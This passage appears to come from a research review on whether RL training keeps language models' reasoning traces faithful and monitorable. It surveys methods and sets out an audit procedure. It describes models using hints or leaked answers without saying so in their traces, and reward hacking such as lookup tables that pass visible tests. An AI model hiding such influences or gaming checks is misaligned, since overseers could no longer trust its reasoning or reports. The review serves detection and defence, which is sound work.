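Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains partly to more uniform outputs. Checkpoints that chose words less randomly tended to have higher scores. On medical questions, the correlation between randomness and score was about −0.82 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model may have settled on a narrower set of reasoning patterns that were easier to monitor. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that outcome-based training improves arithmetic by changing which outputs a model produces, not how it represents reasoning errors internally.

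The researchers also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Checkpoints with higher scores attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. Attention from the answer to the trace tended to be lower. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains didn't come from answers relying more on the traces. They warn that a model could score well by attending closely to the prompt, even if its trace were only a plausible rationalisation.

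Attention is a weak measure of reliance, however, because a model can attend little to the trace overall and still take from it a number that decides the answer. The correlations also compare checkpoints that differ in many ways. To test reliance more directly, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores also tended to follow the altered traces more. For the smaller model, this was true in mathematics but not consistently elsewhere.

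This makes it less certain that reliance didn't grow. But the traces for three of the five test sets came from the larger Qwen3-32B, so the test mainly measures whether a model follows a trace it is given, not whether it needs its own.

*Correlation or Causation* gives stronger evidence that outcome-based training can make a model rely more on its written reasoning, though its example, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters. R1 thinks at length and then writes out a solution. Replacing the solution steps with random reasoning lowered its accuracy on multiplication from 99% to 65%. Replacing the thinking made almost no difference, perhaps because R1 could still read the answer from the intact solution. Distilled models didn't show the same improvement in the link between reasoning and answer.

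### Why the findings differ

A trace may reveal one kind of influence and not another. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) used a similar score to study influence from the reward instead of a hint, in three models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. In their traces, the models mainly wrote about staying within the limit, but their answers could be three times too long.

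Across three such tasks, the average score was only 0.13, and the monitor flagged 18% of the responses that exploited the reward. Closer attention to the prompt might make a model more likely to mention a hint, but it wouldn't reveal a preference the model had learned from its reward. The same was true of the small loan model, whose prompts never stated the rule that determined its recommendations.

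*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. Training shapes a trace to help produce a rewarded answer, but a monitor uses the trace for a different purpose and succeeds if it still contains the information the monitor needs. On a hard mathematics problem, the reward helps preserve the calculation because the model needs it to reach the answer. The reward doesn't preserve a mention of a hint in the same way, because the model can use the hint without mentioning it.

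The starting model probably matters too. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned hints less as it trained on mathematics, whereas the scores of Xiong and colleagues' models rose in the first 300 steps of mathematics training. Both studies rewarded right answers and tested the models with wrong hints. Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long traces, so they may have had more of a habit of discussing the prompt, which training could then strengthen. But the studies also used different measures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

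The length of training could also affect the result. About a third of the early gain from mathematics had disappeared by step 800, so a study that stopped at step 300 would show a larger gain than one that continued to step 800.

The effect of problem difficulty is less clear. Yu and colleagues saw improvement on hard problems, but Xiong and colleagues found that training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems gave an average monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. They suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely to learn from them. But they counted a problem as hard if the model got 1 to 8 right answers in 16 attempts, and even at one in 16, a group of 16 responses would contain a right answer about 64% of the time. The training limit of 4,096 tokens may have made right answers rarer by cutting off long attempts, but too few rewards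 may not fully explain the lower score.

Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens didn't help the monitor, at least on problems of mixed difficulty. The average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model performed slightly better. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the longer responses contained more diffuse and redundant reasoning.

The models were also harder to monitor when the test questions were harder. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a model can't work out an answer, it may fall back on the hint without clearly saying so. Difficulty could therefore raise CIR by making the model work through the problem in writing, but lower the monitorability score by making the model more likely to use a hint without acknowledging it.

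## Which additions to training keep the reasoning tied to the answer?

Outcome-only training ties the answer to the reasoning trace only when the trace helps the model succeed. The best-supported ways to tie them more reliably are training on a few dozen worked examples before reinforcement learning and changing how the model learns from its reward. Both improved measures of faithfulness that the training did not reward. Rewarding such a measure directly also raises it, but the model may then learn to score well without becoming more faithful.

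Applying the KL penalty only to the output, rewarding consistent use of one language, and training a model to admit using cues each address one fault. Most of the additions in this section instead target either the link between the reasoning trace and the answer or the truth of the reasoning steps.

### Worked examples before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues returned to eight puzzles on which Qwen2.5-3B had ended with CIR and SR near zero, including sudoku, futoshiki and matrix rotation. They suspected that the model rarely wrote useful reasoning on these puzzles, so they had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, solve examples step by step as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on these traces, but not on the final answers, before starting GRPO.

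| Worked traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

With the larger sets of traces, accuracy rose from about 0.3 to between 0.5 and 0.63. On the matrix puzzle, the model now wrote out the grid after an operation instead of only listing its plan. Both measures improved further during GRPO, as expected when training selects for success. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, CIR and SR were also higher after 8 or 64 worked traces.

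Neither measure was part of the training signal, so training did not reward the model for inflating its scores. The method also needs little data, since 64 traces were enough to bring CIR to its highest level. But training on example traces doesn't ensure that the model's own traces mention everything important. The distilled models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested had learned from many worked traces, yet they often left out the hint that had changed their answer.

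### Adding CIR or SR to the reward

A group without a stronger model to learn from could reward the measures themselves. Yu and colleagues tried this with

$$R=r_{\text{out}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=r_{\text{out}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is the usual score for the answer. To save computation, they estimated CIR from ten points in the trace instead of every token. The best results came with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1. CIR and SR both rose, whichever one the researchers rewarded, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three further runs with a CIR reward gave similar final accuracy, although outcome-only training was ahead early on. The SR reward needs calls to GPT-4o mini throughout training, and the cost prevented the researchers from repeating those runs.

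A model can easily earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. A trace that reads "Three pens cost £2, and we need the price of twelve" lets the verifier solve the problem itself. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained, so copying can't account for all of them.

A different weakness of CIR is that it is high whenever the final answer stays unlikely until late in the trace, even if the earlier text is nonsense. In one published example, the model trained with the CIR reward was asked how many swaps would make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. It filled two lists with numbers such as 992, 210 and 689, then answered 557, which appears in neither list. On the same kind of puzzle, the model trained with the SR reward found that two patterns each needed ten swaps and concluded that the minimum was −1 because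 the two numbers were equal.

These are single examples, but GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, found concrete steps and explicit calculations more often after training with either reward. GPT-4o mini had also supplied the SR reward, so this is not a fully independent check for the SR-trained model. Concrete steps can also be wrong, as in the swap puzzles.

The reward weights also matter, because with $\alpha=1$ a wrong answer with a self-contained trace earns 1 point, the same as a right answer with a vague trace. On tasks the model almost never solves, the extra reward can therefore teach it to write explicit steps without teaching it to solve the problem. Yu and colleagues found that the rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on such tasks.

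### Rewarding one measure and testing others

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can satisfy one measure of faithfulness without improving on others. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, which is larger than most models studied in this field, with different rewards and gave each copy the same three tests.

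One test counted how often the model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Another cut the trace short and gave a higher score if the model needed more of the trace to answer correctly. The last inserted mistakes into the trace and gave a higher score if they affected the answer more. The table gives averages over four reasoning benchmarks.

| What the training rewarded | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Cutting score | Mistake score |
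|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51% | 66% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Right answers | 54% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Acknowledging hints | 46% | 78% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Traces that other models can follow | 48% | 70% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on right answers | 53% | 68% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Rewarding acknowledgement made the model acknowledge hints more, but its answers depended less on its traces. Accuracy also fell, but that can't explain the weaker dependence, because wrong answers tend to raise the cutting score. By contrast, the drop in the cutting score after training on right answers may partly reflect higher accuracy.

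The reward in the last two rows came from three "listener" models. Each received the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a trace, continued the reasoning and gave an answer. The original model earned a point whenever a listener's answer matched its own, whether or not that answer was correct. All three faithfulness scores rose, although the training had rewarded none of them. Accuracy fell, but it rose above its starting level after fine-tuning on the correct answers, with the traces excluded from the training loss.

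Combining the listener reward with a reward for right answers worked poorly. Accuracy was 50%, and faithfulness did not improve. Yu and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because they weighted the answer and the extra measure equally. Here, the listener reward was worth up to nine points and a right answer only three.

### Rewarding steps that the source supports

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in another sense. Its models answer questions about a passage, and a sentence in the trace counts as faithful if the passage supports it. A trace could pass this test and still be post-hoc, so "supported" is a clearer word.

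Before further training, the distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a supported answer to 67% of questions about news articles. Every sentence was supported in only 6% of its traces. During outcome-only GRPO, its answers became better supported while fully supported traces became rarer. Trace length could have contributed. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 60% of ten-sentence traces will be fully supported, but only 13% of forty-sentence traces will.

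FaithRL gives every token in a response a reward of −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, a small checking model scores each sentence in the trace, giving +1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it doesn't. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model being trained also writes a new continuation from just before that sentence. The two versions share the text before that point, so the difference in their rewards is applied to the text after it, whereas ordinary GRPO applies it to the whole response.

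The table shows averages over five question-answering datasets. Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures the overlap in words with the reference answer.

| Model | Training | Supported answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| | FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 81.3% | 60.2 |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 80.0% | 63.7 |
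| | FaithRL | 83.5% | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| | Outcome-only GRPO | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| | FaithRL | 91.5% | 73.7 |

Most of the improvement in support seems to come from the rewritten continuations. Without them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers 67.2% of the time, barely more than before training.

The sentence rewards also led to reward hacking. When asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, the model kept restating who had directed each film. Nearly every sentence was true, but the model never compared the two birth dates in its reasoning. Nie and colleagues added one penalty for sentences that closely resemble earlier ones and another for repeated phrases.

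FaithRL used one model to check sentences during training and a different one, Qwen3-32B, to evaluate the results. In responses with right answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% in Qwen3-1.7B. Training the DeepSeek model took 33 GPU-hours with FaithRL and 24 with GRPO, but FaithRL took less time than GRPO for both Qwen models, whose traces became much shorter.

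None of this tests whether the answer depends on the trace, but there is some evidence that the false statements mattered. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on false statements in traces that had led to right answers, and the DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59% of them. That figure is inflated because the researchers kept only the hardest of every five questions, but the errors seem to reflect misreadings that can affect other answers.

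### Filtering out text written after the answer is settled

Another approach uses a model's internal activity to judge its traces. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) cut traces from distilled 7- and 8-billion-parameter models after each step and asked for an answer. They labelled every step after the first correct answer as unnecessary and trained a probe to recognise such steps from the original model's internal activity. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model processed each new response so that the probe could score it.

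With the probe's average score for a response written as $\bar p$, their method, ProFIL, changes the reward to

$$\tilde r=\begin{cases}r&\text{if }\bar p<\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It also sets the advantage of a filtered response to zero, so that response has no direct effect on the update. Suppose the probe flags one of the three right answers in the earlier group of eight responses. The mean reward falls to 0.25, so the other two right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. A wrong response that the probe flags also gets an advantage of zero, instead of the usual negative one.

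| Task | Flagged, ordinary GRPO | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| Programming | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| General knowledge | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal report reductions of 11–100%, but the 100% reduction on GSM8K was from three flagged responses out of 500 to none. Only the programming result is clearly larger than chance would explain, and accuracy there fell slightly at the end of training. They trained each version only once.

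These scores need independent checks because the same probe also supplied the training signal. GPT-4.1, which was not given the probe's scores, classified 73% of programming traces as faithful after ProFIL and 49% after ordinary GRPO. In blind comparisons, another judge found the trace from ordinary GRPO more padded in 57–72% of pairs, depending on the task.

The researchers also relabelled programming traces by cutting them again, and found the probe still separated the two kinds perfectly. This suggests the model hadn't learned to fool the probe. The perfect result is surprising, though, because the probe had made some errors on the original model's traces.

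Removing unnecessary text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. In the earlier multiplication example, where nine-tenths of the trace was checking, deleting the checks would raise CIR from about 0.07 to about 0.7 without changing the calculation. A trace with only one step has no later steps to flag, so it would pass even if the answer was already determined before the model wrote that step. ProFIL therefore reduces padding, but it can't rule out a short post-hoc explanation.

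### Length penalties

A length penalty is a simpler way to discourage padding. Parekh and Goyal tried one on the programming task, and the share of flagged responses rose from 26.7% to 37.4%. With 131 test problems, that increase could be due to chance. The penalty was also weak. Removing 1,000 characters gained only 0.025 points, and the average trace became just 8% shorter.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) tested stronger penalties on distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A right answer earned

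$$1-\alpha\,\sigma(z),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average correct response to the same question. With $\alpha=0.4$, a correct response of average length earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71. A wrong answer earns nothing. Stronger penalties cut the number of tokens by up to half, with accuracy no lower than before training.

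The study reported that these penalties made traces less faithful, but it measured faithfulness by adding a hint and then searching the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". This rule counts a trace as faithful even if it mentions the professor's opinion only to reject it, and a shorter trace has less room for such remarks.

In later tests of the same models, a language-model judge counted a trace as faithful only if it stated that the answer depended on the hint. By that standard, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. It also rose in newly trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the shift towards shorter responses accounted for less than half of the increase under the strongest penalty.

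The stricter definition is better for deciding whether a trace reveals a hint's influence, but the rates also varied with where the hint appeared in the prompt. The evidence therefore doesn't show that length penalties generally harm faithfulness or reliably improve it. Length penalties can also cause other problems. When asked to rewrite a program in full, the most heavily penalised model often left out unchanged parts of the code, and its traces didn't reveal that it would.

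### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. An ordinary update can strengthen any route from the prompt to a rewarded answer, including one that bypasses the trace. They tried four ways to weaken the direct route:

- an update mask, which stops the answer tokens from drawing directly on the prompt while the model calculates the update;
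- a gradient mask, which leaves that calculation unchanged but stops the update from strengthening the direct links;
- trace-only updates, in which only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to changes in the network's weights;
- adversarial training, which distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt during the update, so that the direct route becomes less reliable.

On the arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, all four additions made Gemma 3 1B mention the guess much more often than ordinary GRPO did. Trace-only updates also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. Tests that changed the number in the prompt or the trace showed that the trace had gained influence over the answer, though less consistently with adversarial training.

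The program-repair task was harder to fix, and the 4-billion-parameter model still learned to pass the visible tests with lookup tables under every method. But with every method except the gradient mask, the lookup table appeared in its traces much more often. Trace-only updates gave the most stable results, and the 12-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

Jia and colleagues also applied trace-only updates to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using mathematics problems without hints. The resulting model was as accurate as the one trained with ordinary GRPO and followed wrong hints about as often in later tests. When it followed a wrong hint, its trace reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90% of the time. This rate fell during training for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

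These results avoid the main problem with rewarding a faithfulness measure, because the reward depended only on the answer. The tests of what the traces mentioned are more convincing than the study's gradient-based scores, because those scores measure something close to what the methods alter. The two masks were impractical for the 7-billion-parameter model because they need memory that grows with the square of the response length. Trace-only updates avoid this problem.

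The published program-repair traces suggest a limit to this approach. They contained the lookup-table code itself, which the model then repeated as its answer. Readers can therefore see the cheating, and the answer can depend on the trace. But a model could draft any answer in the trace and then copy it. If the trace about twelve pens contained only "£8", the final answer might depend on it completely, and the reader would still not know where the £8 came from.

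## How can a training run be audited for unfaithful reasoning?

A reasoning trace such as a bare "£8" can pass one test and fail another, so an audit should apply several tests to the same saved checkpoints and compare the results with those of the starting model. One person with one small run can do this, since most of the tests require only short answers from the model.

### Before training

1. Save the starting model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for extracting answers.
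2. Set aside about 1,000 questions that the model will never train on, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. Otherwise an easier batch could look like a change in the model.
3. Plan at least three training runs with different random seeds, because one run may find a shortcut that another misses.
4. Plan a matched run that trains the model to answer directly, as Yu and colleagues did, to test whether writing a trace helps.
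5. Measure how often the starting model is right when it must answer at once from the question alone. If it rarely needs a trace, altering the trace will reveal little.

Auditors need to check by hand the rule that extracts answers from responses, because it can determine whether a run looks successful. In an exploratory experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems and compared three rules. The loosest accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere in it, another took the last number, and the strictest took only a number inside answer tags. Across 500 responses, 30% of those the loosest rule accepted should have been rejected, while the strictest rule missed 69% of the right answers.

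When the reward used the tag rule, accuracy by that rule rose from 10% to 27%. But the share of responses with proper tags also rose, from 42% to 89%. Among properly tagged responses, accuracy rose only from about 24% to 30%, so most of the apparent gain came from formatting.

Whether accuracy rose or fell also depended on the sampling method. After training with the last-number rule, accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 26.5% to 32.5%. But when the model always chose its most likely next token, it got 16 of 50 test questions right, down from 23 before training. The experiment used one seed, and a drop of seven in 50 could be chance.

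Extraction errors can also distort tests of faithfulness. If cutting a trace makes the model omit its answer tags, the tag rule will record a changed answer, and the trace will seem more important than it was.

Tu, Wu and colleagues describe three further problems in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025): giving the trained model more attempts than the original, mistaking a greater willingness to answer for greater ability, and testing on questions from the training data. When they reran published models under standard settings, one 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME differed from the published 39.33% by 7.87 points. They recommend matching the number of attempts, repeating measurements, and tracking unanswered questions and the model's confidence.

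An audit that uses cue tests should also separately report how many responses had no readable answer. *Lie to Me* excluded these responses from its accuracy figures, up to 58 of 498 for one model. If that number changes during training, the accuracy figures from before and after training cover different questions.

### What to log during training

Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps is enough for a short run. At each checkpoint, the model answers the held-out questions and a script records a few simple statistics.

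| Log | What it can detect | What it misses | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Traces that vanish or shrink to a plan | Shortcuts behind traces of normal length | The model drops needless checks |
| Share that hit the token limit | Endless repetition and long gibberish | Short gibberish | The limit is too low for honest work |
| Share with a language switch | Language mixing | Whether the switch affects the answer | Names or quotations from the question |
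| Repeated or placeholder text | Loops and copied instructions | Vague text in new words | A calculation that repeats similar steps |
| KL for reasoning and answer tokens | Which part of the response has changed | Whether the trace is true | A harmless change of format |

For the last row, we average the log ratio between the current and starting models over the reasoning tokens $C$:

$$K_C=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t\in C}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(o_t)}$$

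The same average over the answer tokens gives $K_A$. A high $K_A$ means that the starting model would probably have given a different answer after the same trace, so the answer may no longer follow from the trace as it once did. But $K_A$ can stay low if the trained model distorts its reasoning to support an answer it copied from the prompt, because the starting model would also give that answer after reading that reasoning.

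These logs can't rule out a hidden shortcut. Wang and colleagues trained some models with answers disguised as problem numbers and others without them, and trace length and total KL changed in much the same way in both groups. The logs can still catch problems that other tests miss. In one of the team's programming runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B stopped writing traces altogether, so there were none to cut or read.

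### Cutting traces short

For CIR, an auditor can use Yu and colleagues' cheaper ten-point version, and should also record the answer's probability before the trace begins.

In a test called TRACE, Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning trace at different points, forced the model to answer, and recorded how often its answers earned the reward. For mathematics, they sampled five answers at each cut. They then plotted the share of answers that earned the reward against the fraction of the trace kept, and used the area under this curve as the score.

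Suppose we cut a trace at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the shares are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. Averaging each neighbouring pair, multiplying each average by 0.25 and adding the results gives an area of 0.475, which is the score. A model that copies a leaked answer might have shares of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.975.

TRACE can detect shortcuts that CIR misses, because it checks whether early answers earn the reward rather than whether they match one particular answer. In one experiment, the checker wrongly accepted any negative number, and some models wrote an ordinary solution and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Their early answers might be different negative numbers, which would make the final answer seem to depend on the trace when measured by CIR, even though all of them earned the reward.

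Wang and colleagues' method, TRACE, flags a response when its TRACE score exceeds the starting model's average. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that were correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on leaked mathematics answers, F1 was nearly 1.0 for TRACE and about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces. On programming problems, F1 was about 0.6 for TRACE and below 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces.

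TRACE also helped to find a shortcut. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem numbers. This was easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the researchers had already mentioned in the prompt that shortcuts typically involved hints at the start of the question.

As with CIR, a long check after an honest solution can cause a false alarm. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no shortcut. The test can also miss a shortcut that the starting model already used, because that raises the threshold. It can miss a shortcut that takes several steps to work out, too. Reading the trace may work better for shortcuts of this kind, since Wang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter reader did well when the model had to calculate the answer from the hint.

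### Inserting an error

Another test is to change one reasoning step and check whether the error reaches the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions with at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

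Only 3.9% of errors in Gemma 2 9B's GSM8K solutions led to wrong answers, compared with 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of error explained little of this difference. On multi-step arithmetic, one of the harder tasks, 64.5% of numerical errors led to wrong answers.

Comparing checkpoints can create a false alarm, because a model that has become better at a task may recover from more errors even if it still uses its reasoning. An auditor should use questions that both the starting and trained models answer correctly, and also test some harder ones. Jia and Mu attribute the low rate of error propagation in a distilled DeepSeek model to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made that model by supervised fine-tuning alone. *RFEval* (2026) compares released versions of two 7-billion-parameter models and reports that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. Checkpoints from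 the auditor's own training run allow a cleaner comparison than released models do.

Open correction isn't always a good sign either. In work by Wang and colleagues, one model calculated a result, found that it conflicted with the leaked answer and "corrected" the result to match. These corrections disappeared when the researchers removed the leak.

It is also hard to tell open correction from silent recovery. Among 15,336 continuations without a wrong answer, a judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% as silent, depending on its instructions. Two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases on whether the error had led to a wrong answer, so the rate at which errors lead to wrong answers is safer to report.

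The inserted error shouldn't state a final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B finished solutions to read before answering. The model was right 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the answer line was wrong, and 95% of the time when the reasoning was faulty but the answer line was correct. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the answer line was present and by only 4 when it was absent.

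Corrupting the end of a trace can measure whether a model copies a stated answer. Garcia recommends checking the model's accuracy from the question alone, noting where the answer appears, and testing errors at the beginning, middle and end. Jia and Mu cut the trace after the error, which removes the original answer line. But some of their inserted errors stated a wrong answer, so changing an intermediate number is better for an audit.

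### Recovering the answer and testing cues

A low SR suggests that the trace is vague or unreadable, but it may also mean that the verifier is too weak or that the trace refers to "the second row" without copying it out. SR only measures whether the verifier's two answers match each other, so an auditor should also record whether they match the model's answer.

A model judge may not catch the missing steps that SR lets through. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), model judges accepted 78–99% of solutions with a required calculation missing. The judges were told to assess whether the answer followed, and a judge that can supply the calculation itself may reasonably accept the solution, but its approval won't warn a reader that a step is missing.

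Cue tests detect influences that a reasoning trace omits, but only those the auditor thinks to test. Each question needs at least one sample with the cue and two without it. Differences between the uncued samples show how often the model changes its answer by chance, which could otherwise be mistaken for an unacknowledged effect of the cue. The test also misses cues that change the model's confidence but not its answer.

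The next problem is deciding whether a trace admits using the cue. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces from twelve models with 7 billion to a trillion parameters. A list of text patterns classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, the same list plus a panel of language models classified 82.6% as faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone classified 69.7% as faithful.

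The gap was widest for cues that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. The pattern list and panel together counted 97.3% of those traces as faithful, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. Sonnet had to judge whether the cue was a reason for the answer, so a passing mention wasn't enough. In 883 cases, only the pattern list and panel counted the trace as faithful, and in two cases only Sonnet did.

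An auditor should keep the same classifier throughout and also report results from a second one. This needn't cost much. Young paid $48.99 for Sonnet's judgments, or about $2.40 per 500 traces.

### Checking the judge

The tests so far can miss false steps that happen to lead to a right answer. Finding these steps usually requires another model to judge the reasoning, and research from 2026 gives reason to test that model before relying on it.

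In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) altered 720 correct solutions in several ways. One edit changed a number in the middle of the reasoning. Another changed only the final answer, and another replaced every occurrence of the correct answer with the same wrong one. The table shows how often each judge accepted the altered solutions.

| Solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | 8B distilled DeepSeek |
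|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

None of the judges noticeably reacted to the wrong number in the reasoning. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the answer was right and whether it matched the text before it. Some of the edited numbers may have been in side remarks, but that can't explain why spreading a wrong answer through the reasoning made these two judges more likely to accept it.

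Wen and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter judge to measure correct reasoning, so this result weakens their evidence that outcome rewards improve it. The judges do respond to some differences between solutions. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of solutions with right answers from older Qwen2.5 models, but only 5% of those from newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the difference.

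Judges do better when they check one step at a time. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) replaced a step in each of 450 human-checked solutions with an illogical one. When three judges saw that step and the ones before it, they caught 83–95% of the replacements but also flagged 10–30% of the original steps. When they had to find the error in a whole solution, they identified the replaced step only 56–68% of the time and flagged 40–55% of the correct solutions.

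An auditor can estimate these error rates by inserting mistakes into about 100 correct traces and mixing them with unchanged ones. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the faulty traces and $f$ of the clean ones, and flags a share $o$ in the audit, the estimated share with real errors is

$$p=\frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a judge has GPT-4.1's rates on single steps, $s=0.827$ and $f=0.114$, and flags 30% of the steps. The corrected estimate is $0.186/0.713\approx26\%$. DeepSeek-V3.1, with rates of 0.947 and 0.296, would flag about 47% of the same steps. The correction works only if the inserted mistakes are about as hard to notice as the model's own, so reading a few dozen traces by hand is still worthwhile.

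### An invented run from start to finish

The following run and all its figures are invented. A researcher trains a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model with GRPO for 300 steps on arithmetic word problems from two sources. The problems from the second source are numbered, and nobody has noticed that each problem's number is also its answer. The held-out set has 500 questions from each source.

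The cutting, verifier and error tests use 500 questions that both the starting and final models answered correctly, half from each source.

| Measurement | Starting model | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 81% |
| Average trace length | 210 tokens | 220 tokens |
| Responses that hit the token limit | 3% | 2% |
| Mixed languages or placeholder text | 1% | 1% |
| KL per reasoning token | 0 | 0.03 |
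| KL per answer token | 0 | 0.02 |
| SR | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| CIR | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| TRACE | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Inserted errors that reach the answer | 40% | 25% |

The first seven rows look healthy, but the last three suggest that the answers depend less on the traces. Before investigating, the researcher checks whether the fall from 40% to 25% could be chance. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ responses, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is

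$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

When errors reach the answer in 125 of 500 responses, the interval runs from 21% to 29%. The starting model's 200 of 500 gives 36% to 44%, so the fall is clear. With only 64 responses, 16 such errors would give an interval of 16% to 37%, and the starting model's 26 would give 29% to 53%, so the same fall would be much less certain.

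Sorting the responses by TRACE score shows that nearly all the high scores come from the second source.

| Measurement at step 300 | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 98% |
| Accuracy of the direct-answer run | 30% | 98% |
| CIR | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| TRACE | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Inserted errors that reach the answer | 40% | 10% |

The model still relies on its reasoning for problems from the first source, but not for those from the second. When the researcher deletes the problem numbers, accuracy on the second source falls to 63%, which confirms that the model was using them as a shortcut.

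For the cue test, the researcher puts a wrong problem number on 500 questions. The trained model gives that number as its answer 460 times, compared with twice when the number is absent. Its traces mention the number in 18 of the 460 cases, or 4%, with an interval of 2% to 6%. The starting model gives the wrong number only 20 times and mentions it once, or 5%, with an interval of 1% to 24%. The trained model clearly leaves the shortcut out of most of its traces, but the researcher can't tell whether training made it less likely to mention one. More samples from the starting model would narrow the second interval.

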